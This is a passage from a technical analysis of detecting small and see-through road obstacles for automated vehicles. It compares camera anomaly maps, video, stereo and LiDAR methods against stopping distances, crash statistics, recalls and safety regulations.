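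Suppose an object shifts the anomaly score by half the standard deviation of ordinary road scores. In one frame, the shift disappears in the scatter. If the errors in successive frames were independent, averaging $n$ frames would keep the shift and divide the scatter by $\sqrt{n}$:

$$\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{scatter}} = \frac{0.5\,\sigma}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = 0.5\sqrt{n}$$

After 16 frames, the shift would be twice the scatter. In the earlier mixing model, the opaque 3-by-3-pixel object would reach three standard deviations after 8 frames, while the same object at an opacity of 0.3 would need about 80 frames.

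Random noise in the camera sensor does change from frame to frame. But much of the scatter in road scores comes from cracks, shadows and patches of tar, which are still there in the next frame, and the same network will probably misjudge them in much the same way. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the scatter of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

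However many frames the software averages, the scatter never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. For the object with a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives:

| Correlation between frames | Shift relative to scatter, 4 frames | 16 frames | Unlimited frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

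Even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than a third of the gain at 16 frames. The formula slightly underestimates the gain for a moving car, because the object grows in the image and falls on different parts of the network's grid as the car approaches.

Movement also makes averaging harder. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames span half a second, in which a car covers 7 metres at 50 km/h and 18 metres at 130 km/h. Over those 16 frames, a 15 cm object that starts 100 metres ahead of the faster car moves about 6 rows down the image from the LostAndFound camera at a height of 1.2 metres, which is more than the object's own height in the image. The software therefore has to align the frames to within a pixel or two, or it will average the object's scores with those of bare road. Collecting 80 frames would take 2.6 seconds, and the faster car would then be 5 metres from the object, which would be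 so large in the image that averaging would hardly matter.

### Trials on video

Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared single-image and video methods on four datasets in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*. Three are adapted from existing datasets: LostAndFound, SOS (from Germany) and LidarSOD (the Indian small-obstacle dataset on which SynBoost missed most obstacles). Because the sequences in these three are short, the team built a fourth, AsRO, from Chinese driving recordings. It has 12,480 frames in 12 sequences, with obstacles such as traffic cones, tricycles and dustbins.

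The comparison includes nine single-image scores, two existing video segmentation models and two video models of the team's own. The more successful of the team's models, CC-SAM2, passes two frames at a time through the frozen video version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM 2) and trains only a new final stage that assigns the known classes. It needs no foreign objects for training.

To measure consistency, Rai and colleagues look at the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a short window and count the share that a method marks in every frame. They do the same for the background and combine the two shares in a harmonic mean, so a method can't score well by marking everything. An obstacle that moves by more than its own size between frames has no such pixels, so the measure says little about small, distant ones. These are some of the results on LostAndFound, in percent:

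| Method | Input | AuPRC | FPR95 | Component F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Image | 10.4 | 36.1 | 44.3 | 52.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Image | 15.0 | 22.8 | 41.3 | 48.9 |
| RbA | Image | 43.0 | 94.4 | 7.5 | 36.5 |
| M2F-Video | Video | 60.5 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| CC-SAM2 | Video | 57.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 | 54.2 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four collections. It also has the best consistency on three, but on SOS it reaches only 43.3 percent, compared with 60.2 for maximum logit. By component F1, the best single-image methods beat it clearly on every collection except AsRO, where all the tested methods score below half a percent. Its advantage in consistency is largest on AsRO, at 8.3 percent compared with 1.9 for the next best method. (The scores of the team's other model, HM2F-Video, are hard to trust. Its AuPRC on SOS is 1.23 in the main comparison and 53.89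 in a later test.)

Rai and colleagues attribute the lower false-alarm rate to the use of temporal information. But CC-SAM2's image encoder, which was trained on millions of outlined objects, also differs from those of the single-image methods, and they report no single-frame version to show how much the second frame adds. On SOS, AuPRC fell from 65.3 with two frames to 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. The team says this is probably because the labelled frames come only about three times a second, so neighbouring frames differ too much. At a higher frame rate, more frames might help, though the averaging formula suggests that the errors would then be more alike too.

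The collections can't show whether video helps detect the smallest obstacles, because the team removed those below 100 pixels in LidarSOD and below 225 pixels in SOS and LostAndFound. In the LostAndFound camera's images, a 30 cm box covers fewer than 225 pixels beyond about 46 metres. By Chan and colleagues' count, the average obstacle in LidarSOD covers 0.03 percent of the image, or about 280 pixels, so the cutoff may have removed many. The comparison also omits the simplest remedy, aligning one detector's anomaly maps over several frames and averaging them.

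### Two cameras and the shape of the road

The stereo method published with LostAndFound tells obstacles from road by their geometry, without class labels. Its two cameras, 21 cm apart, see the same point at slightly different positions, and the shift between the two images, called disparity, is larger for nearer points:

$$d = \frac{f\,B}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the spacing of the cameras and $Z$ the distance. On a flat road seen from a height $C$, disparity shrinks by $B/C$ pixels with each row towards the horizon. On an upright surface it stays the same in every row, because every row is equally far away. Across an obstacle that is $h$ pixels high, the two predictions therefore differ by up to

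$$\Delta d = \frac{B}{C}\,h$$

For each small patch of one camera's image, Pinggera and colleagues' program finds the best-fitting roughly level plane and the best-fitting roughly upright plane. It uses each plane to predict where the patch's brightness pattern should appear in the other camera's image. If the upright plane's prediction matches that image sufficiently better, the program marks an obstacle. Because the program tests each patch separately, the road as a whole doesn't have to be flat. In one test scene with a double kink in the road, this method found a tyre that the other stereo methods missed.

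With the cameras 1.2 metres above the road, $B/C$ is 0.175. The difference is about one pixel for a 5 cm obstacle at 20 metres, the smallest for which the team reports success, and less than half a pixel for the same obstacle at 42 metres. This fits the method's limit of less than 40 metres for very small obstacles with this camera setup, given by Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016) in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*.

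Stereo can reveal obstacles that an anomaly map misses. A grey concrete block might have the same logits as the asphalt around it, but if its surface has some texture, it fits an upright plane better than the road plane. But the program leaves patches with too little texture unclassified, and it has little to measure on low objects. None of the stereo methods in the comparison found a square timber lying on the road. Pinggera and colleagues excluded objects lower than 5 cm from their results because they considered them harmless.

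A clear panel would probably pass the test as road, because stereo cameras tend to measure the distance to whatever is behind glass. A plastic film lying flat fits the road plane however opaque it is.

### Adding a network to the stereo test

Ramos and colleagues combined the stereo test with a network that labels each pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background. Both parts report obstacles as narrow upright boxes, and an obstacle counts as found if one box mostly overlaps it. The team calls this rule optimistic. On the LostAndFound test images, the results were:

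| System | Obstacles found | False boxes per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo only | 55.4% | 0.573 |
| Network only | 73.8% | 0.103 |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.009 |
| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.669 |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 0.496 |

The network and stereo miss partly different obstacles. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.446 × 0.262, or about 12 percent of the obstacles. The combined system, which counts a detection by either one, missed 16 percent, so some obstacles are hard for both, but the overlap is far from complete. In one scene, the network found two obstacles that stereo missed. They were 5 cm high and 42 metres away, which makes each less than 3 pixels high by the projection formula. In another scene, stereo found a child on a toy car that the network only partly marked because it had learned to treat people and vehicles as background.

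The weighted combination multiplies three confidences for each box, from the network, the stereo test and a simpler check of the disparities. With equal odds beforehand, the result is

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2 p_3}{p_1 p_2 p_3 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)}$$

Three values of 0.6 combine to 0.77, which passes the system's threshold of 0.7. Like frame averaging, the formula assumes independent errors. It also applies only where at least one part has proposed a box, so it can't recover an obstacle that both parts missed.

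The network was trained on LostAndFound obstacles, and only 9 of the 35 objects in the test set are missing from the training images, so its 73.8 percent doesn't measure how well it detects unknown objects. The stereo result doesn't have this weakness, because the stereo method wasn't trained on particular objects.

### The gaps between LiDAR beams

LiDAR works in the dark, but its measurements are far coarser than a camera's pixels. The scanner in Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, spreads 128 beams over a vertical angle of 45 degrees, about 0.35 degrees apart if the spacing is even. The gap between neighbouring beams at distance $Z$ is then

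$$g = Z \tan(0.35^\circ)$$

For an upright object 15 cm high, this gives:

| Distance | Gap between beams | Chance that a beam hits the object |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 cm | 100% |
| 50 m | 31 cm | 49% |
| 100 m | 62 cm | 24% |

At 100 metres, the object is likely to fall between two beams and return no laser light, though the LostAndFound camera would still show it about 3.5 pixels high. The next scan may not help much. This scanner makes ten scans per second, so a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between scans. If the scanner is 1.8 metres above a flat road, that movement shifts the beams by only about 2.5 cm on the object. The beams would shift more if the car pitched, and a scanner with its beams packed closely around the horizon would also do better.

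### Unknown objects in LiDAR data

STU contains 70 sequences with anomalies, from buckets and shoes to ladders and surfboards, recorded with the 128-beam scanner and eight cameras. The labels extend to 150 metres, but the evaluation stops at 50 metres because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that. The evaluation also excludes objects with fewer than five LiDAR points. Beyond about 24 metres, a 15 cm object catches at most one row of points, so it counts only if that row has at least five. The results therefore do not cover the objects that LiDAR is most likely to miss.

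Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five scoring methods from camera images to LiDAR points. These are the average precisions of three of them by distance, in percent:

| Method | 0–10 m | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 7.63 | 8.49 | 3.42 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Maximum logit | 2.25 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| RbA | 1.85 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

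All three are close to zero beyond 30 metres. Part of the drop comes from the measure itself, because average precision falls when anomalous points become rarer among ordinary ones, and distant objects return few points. This does not explain the low scores nearby. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the network often gave unknown objects a familiar label with high confidence. It labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle, and commonly labelled large anomalies as pedestrians or vehicles. LiDAR had registered these objects well, but the anomaly map was weak because the network assigned them the wrong class with high confidence.

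The deep ensemble combines three separately trained networks, and Nekrasov and colleagues attribute its lower false-alarm rate to disagreement among them. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 50 times with random parts switched off, had an average precision of only 0.11 percent on the test set, compared with 5.17 percent for the ensemble. This fits the argument about independent errors, since separately trained networks can differ more in their mistakes than repeated runs of one network. However, the two methods also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

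As a control, the team ran camera-only detectors on the front image and scored them at the LiDAR points in view. RbA reached an average precision of 37.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for its LiDAR version on all validation points. The figures cover different areas and come from differently trained networks, but they don't suggest that LiDAR alone could replace a camera.

### Combining cameras with LiDAR

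In *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022) used LiDAR to find candidates and the camera image to check them. Their software segments the camera image to locate the road, then groups the LiDAR points that stand on it into clusters of at least 30 points. A LiDAR object detector removes the clusters it recognises. The software crops the remaining candidates from the camera image and checks them with CLIP, much as Yan and Elger's method checks gaps in the road. It drops any candidate that CLIP assigns to a known class with enough confidence and treats the rest as anomalies.

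In the examples, CLIP often recognised familiar objects that the LiDAR detector had failed to identify. In one scene, LiDAR registered smoke that wasn't visible in the image, and in another it picked out a large box as unknown. The camera step discarded both, the box because CLIP mistook it for a truck. Because either recogniser can reject a candidate, the pipeline resembles the "both must agree" row in the stereo trial. It can remove false alarms but can't add an obstacle that LiDAR missed, even one that is clear in the image. The driving data had no labels for anomalies, so it is unknown how often each case occurs.

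*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), a newer system, uses camera images to adjust the LiDAR scores rather than veto them. It builds on LIDO, the LiDAR-only method from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which compares each point's features with those typical of the known classes. ReinSeg condenses eight camera images into 896 descriptions of image regions. It also places the LiDAR points on an overhead grid, where each occupied cell draws on the descriptions most relevant to it. The result can change a point's features by at most 10 percent of their length, so they stay close to the features LIDO's score was designed for.

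On the STU validation scans, average precision rose from 27.5 percent with LIDO to 35.7 percent with ReinSeg, and FPR95 fell from 34.9 to 10.6 percent. Part of this improvement comes from the LiDAR part, which Zhang and colleagues also retrained on STU's ordinary scenes. Compared with that retrained version, adding images raised average precision by 5.65 points and improved results on 16 of the 19 sequences. At the threshold that catches 95 percent of the anomalous points, ReinSeg still wrongly marks about 10,500 points per scan, while an average scan contains about 45 anomalous points. The 5 percent it misses could include every point of many small objects.

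Two design choices limit what ReinSeg can do for small obstacles. It scores only the points that the laser measured, so an obstacle between two beams gets no score. Each of its 112 descriptions per image covers about 138 by 151 pixels of the original camera image, and an obstacle of 12 pixels would fill less than a thousandth of that area. The images probably help by showing what kind of place a LiDAR point belongs to, such as a kerb or a verge, rather than by showing the obstacle itself.

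Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) extend such tests to bad weather and darkness in *DriveOSS*, with 12,661 frames from six cameras and a 128-beam LiDAR. They test both LiDAR-only and fusion models and conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge. About three quarters of the anomalous points come from clear-weather scenes, so a score pooled over all scenes mostly reflects performance in clear weather.

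DriveOSS includes plastic boxes, foam blocks and garbage bags, but its published categories group objects by use, so they don't separate see-through objects from solid ones. Comparing the two would matter especially for fusion, because combining sensors helps most when they fail on different objects. Cameras and LiDAR could both miss a clear sheet lying flat on the road.

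## What a missed obstacle means for a moving vehicle

A car that misses an obstacle at 150 metres and detects it at 100 may still be able to stop. The distance at which a miss becomes dangerous depends mainly on the car's speed.

### The distance needed to stop

A car first covers some ground while its software reacts and the brakes take hold, then more while it slows down. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and constant braking $a$, the total is

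$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The calculations below assume a 1-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. The table gives the pixel height of an upright obstacle in the LostAndFound camera's image at the last point where the car can still stop.

| Speed | Stopping distance | 5 cm object | 15 cm object | 50 cm object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 8.1 pixels | 24 pixels | 81 pixels |
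| 50 km/h | 30 m | 3.8 pixels | 11.5 pixels | 38 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 92 m | 1.2 pixels | 3.7 pixels | 12.5 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 0.8 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 7.9 pixels |

In town, even the 15 cm object is more than 11 pixels high when the car has to brake. At 130 km/h it is smaller than 3 by 3 pixels, and the earlier mixing model gave a 3-by-3-pixel object a score well within the scatter of ordinary road. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 130 km/h grows to 199 metres, where the object is 1.7 pixels high.

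The formula also gives the highest speed that a known detection range allows. Pinggera and colleagues' stereo method detected 5 cm obstacles at 20 metres, which is enough for a car at 38 km/h. A range of 40 metres would be enough at 60 km/h.

Late detection helps less than one might expect, because the car travels at full speed during the reaction time and loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A car at 100 km/h that detects an obstacle at 60 metres, about two thirds of the distance it needs to stop, still hits it at 71 km/h. Steering around the obstacle may take less room than stopping, but it requires the next lane to be free.

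*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies this kind of test to a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the paper sets the stopping distance at 19 metres and requires an average confidence of 0.75. The detection came too late, making the situation unsafe. A stop sign is a familiar object and the problem was occlusion, so the result doesn't carry over to anomaly maps. But anomaly benchmarks could use the same comparison of confidence with stopping distance.

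### What waiting for more frames costs

Software can wait for several frames before it brakes, either to average their scores or to confirm a detection. The car keeps moving in the meantime, so the first of those frames has to come from farther away. At ten frames per second, the distances become:

| Frames needed | Distance at 100 km/h | 15 cm object there | Distance at 130 km/h | 15 cm object there |
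|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 m | 3.7 pixels | 145 m | 2.4 pixels |
| 5 | 103 m | 3.3 pixels | 159 m | 2.2 pixels |
| 10 | 117 m | 2.9 pixels | 177 m | 1.9 pixels |
| 16 | 134 m | 2.6 pixels | 199 m | 1.7 pixels |

Averaging therefore has to make up for a smaller object as well as for noise.

Confirmation is cheap for a clear obstacle and very expensive for a faint one. Suppose the software brakes after $k$ detections in a row, and each frame has an independent chance $p$ of a detection. The average wait, in frames, is

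$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}$$

Three detections in a row take an average of 3.7 frames if $p$ is 0.9, but 51 frames if $p$ is 0.3. At ten frames per second, 51 frames last about 5 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 140 metres in that time. The wait would be shorter than this because $p$ would rise as the car approached, but the car might already have used much of the distance it needed to stop.

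Slow processing delays braking, just as waiting does. At its finest setting, PixOOD takes 4.7 seconds per image, and a car at 100 km/h covers 131 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance. PixOOD is research code, and a manufacturer could presumably make it faster.

A tracker keeps a record of objects detected in earlier frames, so it can compensate for some missed detections. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after 9 consecutive missed detections, and another 5 misses lead to a crash. This margin exists only because the system had already detected the car. The tracker never starts tracking an obstacle whose anomaly map is weak from the start.

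### A brick and a plastic bag

How faint an object looks is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Seen side-on from 92 metres, a brick 21.5 cm long and 6.5 cm high covers about 9 pixels. A plastic bag 30 cm wide and high covers about 56, but at an opacity of 0.15 it contributes only as much as 8 opaque pixels. If each lies within a single grid cell at stride 8, the brick contributes 14 percent of the cell and the bag 13 percent. The mixing model would give them nearly the same score if their materials had the same logits.

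A car can drive over a bag, but a brick may burst a tyre or fly into another vehicle. An anomaly score contains no information about weight or hardness, so the system needs another source for these. Stereo or LiDAR might measure the object's height, a recogniser such as CLIP might name it, and movement in the wind may suggest that it is a bag. All of these methods work better at close range, when the car has less time to respond.

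A moderate first response can gain some of that time. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a possible obstacle 200 metres ahead. If it does nothing for 2 seconds, it is then 128 metres away and can no longer stop in time. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² instead, after 2 seconds it is 132 metres away and has slowed to 116 km/h. It now needs 118 metres to stop, so it can still avoid a collision, and the object looks 50% larger in the image than it did at 200 metres.

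### The cost of braking for nothing

Needless braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Suppose two cars drive at 100 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the first brakes at 6 m/s² for a shadow. If the second driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 22 km/h. A gap of 28 metres would have been just enough to avoid the collision.

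From May 2024 to March 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated rear-end collisions involving vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) gives no cause for the collisions, so the case can't be used as evidence about false obstacles.

A simple rule connects the two kinds of error. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, braking is worthwhile when the expected cost of not braking exceeds the expected cost of braking for nothing:

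$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ of a real obstacle is above 1 percent. Real obstacles are so rare that an alarm may not meet even this low threshold. Suppose a car meets an obstacle in its path every 1,000 hours and has one false alarm per hour. Even if it detects every obstacle, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, which is too few to justify hard braking. False alarms would have to fall to about one every 10 hours. These numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on the speed, the road and the distance to the car behind.

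Benchmark detectors are far from such a rate. In the test by Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, the original network with a threshold of 0.7 produced only 10 false regions in 1,203 images, but missed 1,511 obstacles. A car processing ten frames per second sees 36,000 images per hour, which at that rate would still give about 300 false regions. Many would repeat the same error in successive frames or lie outside the car's path, so there would be fewer false alarms than that, but the benchmark doesn't show how many fewer.

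Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, recommend measuring precision when false alarms are the more serious error and recall when misses are. For a car, which error is more serious can change from moment to moment. Lowering the detection threshold makes more sense on an empty road than in dense traffic, though it doesn't help if the anomaly map is weak.

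### Crash statistics on road debris

*The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) estimates that each year from 2018 to 2023, debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes in the US, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths. National databases don't record whether debris was involved, so the foundation read 901 police reports from Michigan, worked out what shares of the suspected cases really involved debris, and applied those shares to the whole country. Only 44 of the reports concerned fatal crashes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for annual deaths is 55 to 89.

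| What happened | Crashes per year | Injuries | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object fell from or was thrown up by a vehicle | 23,284 | 2,237 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle hit an object lying on the road | 24,239 | 1,852 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Vehicle crashed after avoiding an object | 5,764 | 1,378 | 35 | 6.1 |

(The last column follows from the others.)

Nearly half the deaths happened after a driver had noticed the object and tried to avoid it, usually by swerving. This suggests that a system that swerves at false alarms could do real harm. It doesn't prove that swerving is more dangerous than driving on, because drivers who swerved safely never appear in police reports.

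Early detection helps little with most objects in the first row, because they appear too close for the vehicle to stop. The second row is closest to the problem of anomaly maps, but it counts human drivers, who may have been distracted or following another vehicle too closely to see the road ahead.

The police reports also don't show how many of the objects were small or see-through. Vehicle parts, nearly all of them tyres, were involved in 29 percent of the crashes. Cargo such as sofas and mattresses was involved in 19 percent, and tools and building materials such as ladders and timber in 9 percent. In 21 percent, the object was unknown. Most of the named examples are larger than a brick, although timber and tyre pieces can be very low to the ground.

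Older totals vary a good deal. Pinggera and colleagues cite 25,000 US debris crashes a year "in 2004" and about 150 deaths from lost cargo in 2011. *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2016) shows that the first figure is an estimate for 2001, published in 2004, which also put deaths at 81 to 90. Federal data for 2010 suggested about 440 deaths. The AAA Foundation warns against comparing its 2025 estimate with its 2016 results because the methods differ, so these numbers don't show whether the roads have become safer or more dangerous.

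Yan and Elger cite a 2016 comment from the German Insurance Association for the claim that unexpected obstacles are a major cause of accidents in Germany. They give no number that can be compared with the American ones.

### Automated vehicles that hit obstacles

The best-documented case concerns thin barriers. In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had already updated the vehicles' software between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last listed collision was on 11 December, and the report doesn't make clear whether that vehicle had the update.

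Waymo attributes the collisions to the way "the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS is the automated driving system). This wording covers a chain that was missed, detected too late or in the wrong place, or detected correctly but handled badly. The field for the cause reads "not reported", and the document doesn't mention anomaly maps or which sensor was involved. A chain across a driveway seems like a typical object for an anomaly map to miss, because it is thin and the background shows through its links, but many gates are large and solid.

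The recall grew out of a wider investigation. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* is based on 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, as well as apparent violations of traffic signals and signs. According to EVMagz, a trade site, NHTSA said that some of the objects were "clearly visible" and that a competent driver would have avoided them. An object that people can see clearly can still produce a weak anomaly map, but NHTSA's remark is only about human visibility, so it can't show what the software registered.

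Two accounts of the investigation, which ended in July 2025, give different figures. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's summary, counts 17 collisions among the 22 incidents and no injuries. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, on the website CarComplaints, gives 367 reports, 109 crashes and one injury. The smaller numbers probably cover the cases that opened the investigation, and the larger ones everything NHTSA had collected by the end. Both sets include many crashes that did not involve small obstacles.

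Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show why a collision or a dangerous manoeuvre is poor evidence of a detection failure:

- On faster roads, a vehicle might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the detection works and the response is wrong. As a stopgap, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps.
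- A vehicle might also drive at speed into a motorway construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which may occur together: the vehicle gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the zone. Only the second is a failure of perception, and a construction zone is not a small obstacle.

NHTSA also examined low-speed impacts during "Actually Smart Summon", a function that lets a Tesla drive to its owner across a car park. The investigation ran from January 2025 to April 2026, but NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) only lists 17 report numbers, not the objects the cars hit.

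These public records show that automated vehicles have hit stationary objects, some of them thin. None of the records links a collision to an anomaly map, and it isn't known whether the vehicles compute one.

### What safety rules ask for

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards in automated driving that come from malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality. A missed obstacle usually falls under ISO 21448, because the car keeps driving even though the camera takes a proper picture and the network processes it as trained.

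ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a weakness in the design and "triggering condition" for the circumstances that turn it into a hazard. For example, the insufficiency might be a feature grid with a stride of 8, and the triggering condition might be a brick 90 metres ahead on grey asphalt. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They then use analysis and testing to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, and they reduce the risk from known ones, for example by improving the detector, limiting the vehicle's speed or keeping it off certain roads. The remaining risk has to meet acceptance criteria that the developer must justify. The standard does not set a universal obstacle size that a car must detect.

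On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted UN Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It covers everything from cars to buses and lorries. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation will apply in each member country that has neither objected nor declined to use it.

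GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence regulators expect under a parallel set of UN rules: tests in simulation, on closed tracks and in real traffic, a safety management system, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. In a safety case, a manufacturer has to argue which obstacles matter on the roads where its cars will drive and how far away the system detects them.

Rules about data recorders could help with the incidents that have so little public documentation. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on how such recorders should treat "detected objects". A record of detected objects could show investigators that a chain was not among them before a collision. It couldn't show why, because the chain would be missing whether the map was weak or was diffuse and discarded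 by later processing.

The EU has a more specific rule for automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) applies to cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", and testers place that object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue when the path is clear. Testers also place the object around the stationary car before a trip starts.

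The regulation defines the smallest relevant object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, which in practice might mean a small child. A car could therefore pass these tests without encountering a brick or a sheet of glass. However, a separate clause requires it to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, including bricks, and the approval authority can ask for additional scenarios. At 30 km/h the car needs only 14 metres to stop, and meeting the same requirements on a motorway would be much harder.

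Railway engineers have proposed a generic test object to stand in for different kinds of obstacle. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) uses plain cubes with edges from 50 cm to 3 metres, placed at set distances along the track. The rationale is that a train mostly needs to detect whether something is there, and that regulators can't yet license obstacle classification based on machine learning. The smallest cube is too large for a road test, and an opaque cube can't test detection of see-through obstacles. But a set of 5, 15 and 50 cm cubes would give road tests obstacles of known size at known distances, which they now lack.

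### What an evaluation would have to report

To support a safety claim, an evaluation has to report the share of obstacles that the system detects while the vehicle still has room to stop, separately for each combination of obstacle size, distance and contrast with the road. It also has to report false alarms per hour at the same threshold, because a developer could otherwise reach any detection rate by lowering the threshold. AuPRC and FPR95 provide neither figure, since both count pixels in individual images.

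*SAFARI* (2026), a study of a robot that inspects sites with a camera, measured detection rates by range for objects from a drinks can 15 cm high to a rubbish bin 1 metre high. Objects that were large enough in the image to detect could still be missed because of transparency, low contrast, poor lighting or lens flare.

SAFARI also treats the lack of a detection as evidence that nothing is there, and gives this evidence less weight at longer range. With the model set for small objects, the weight starts to fall at about 3.6 metres and reaches zero at about 8 metres. But in the trials the robot rarely detected small objects beyond about 3.6 metres, so between these distances the model still gave some weight to evidence that meant very little. The detection rate matters in the same way for a car. If one stretch of road in 1,000 has an obstacle and the detector finds 99 percent of obstacles,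 an empty map lowers the risk to about 1 in 100,000. If it finds 10 percent, the risk is still about 1 in 1,100.

Evaluations need to report separate results for conditions such as darkness and glare. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes this for pedestrian detection, with separate groups for low light, backlight, motion blur, and small or distant people. Its prototype sorts images automatically by simple signals, such as average brightness, sharpness, and the height of the box around a person. For road obstacles, testers could also sort by the difference in brightness between the object and the surrounding asphalt, and by the object's opacity where they know it.

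Each test should be one approach to one obstacle, because 30 frames of the same approach are not 30 independent trials. Testers would record the distance at which the system first detects the obstacle and keeps detecting it. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses this measure for human train drivers, along with time to arrival and reaction time. Distance doesn't work for obstacles that appear suddenly, time to arrival depends heavily on speed, and reaction time requires knowing exactly when the obstacle came into view. For an object lying on the road, distance is the natural choice, and testers can compare it directly with the stopping distance.

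Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of a certain kind of obstacle takes about 300 independent approaches without a miss. Testing every combination of three sizes, three speeds and three levels of contrast takes about 8,100 approaches. LostAndFound-NoKnown, by comparison, has seven kinds of object in twelve scenes. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 hours, a fleet would have to drive about 3,000 hours without one, or 150,000 km at an average of 50 km/h.

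Simulation and pasted images could replace some real approaches if a smaller set of real trials showed that they give the same detection rates. Testers should also keep the anomaly map for every miss to see whether it was diffuse or weak. If it was weak, the developer would need a better network, another sensor, or a speed limit low enough for the obstacle to become visible in time.
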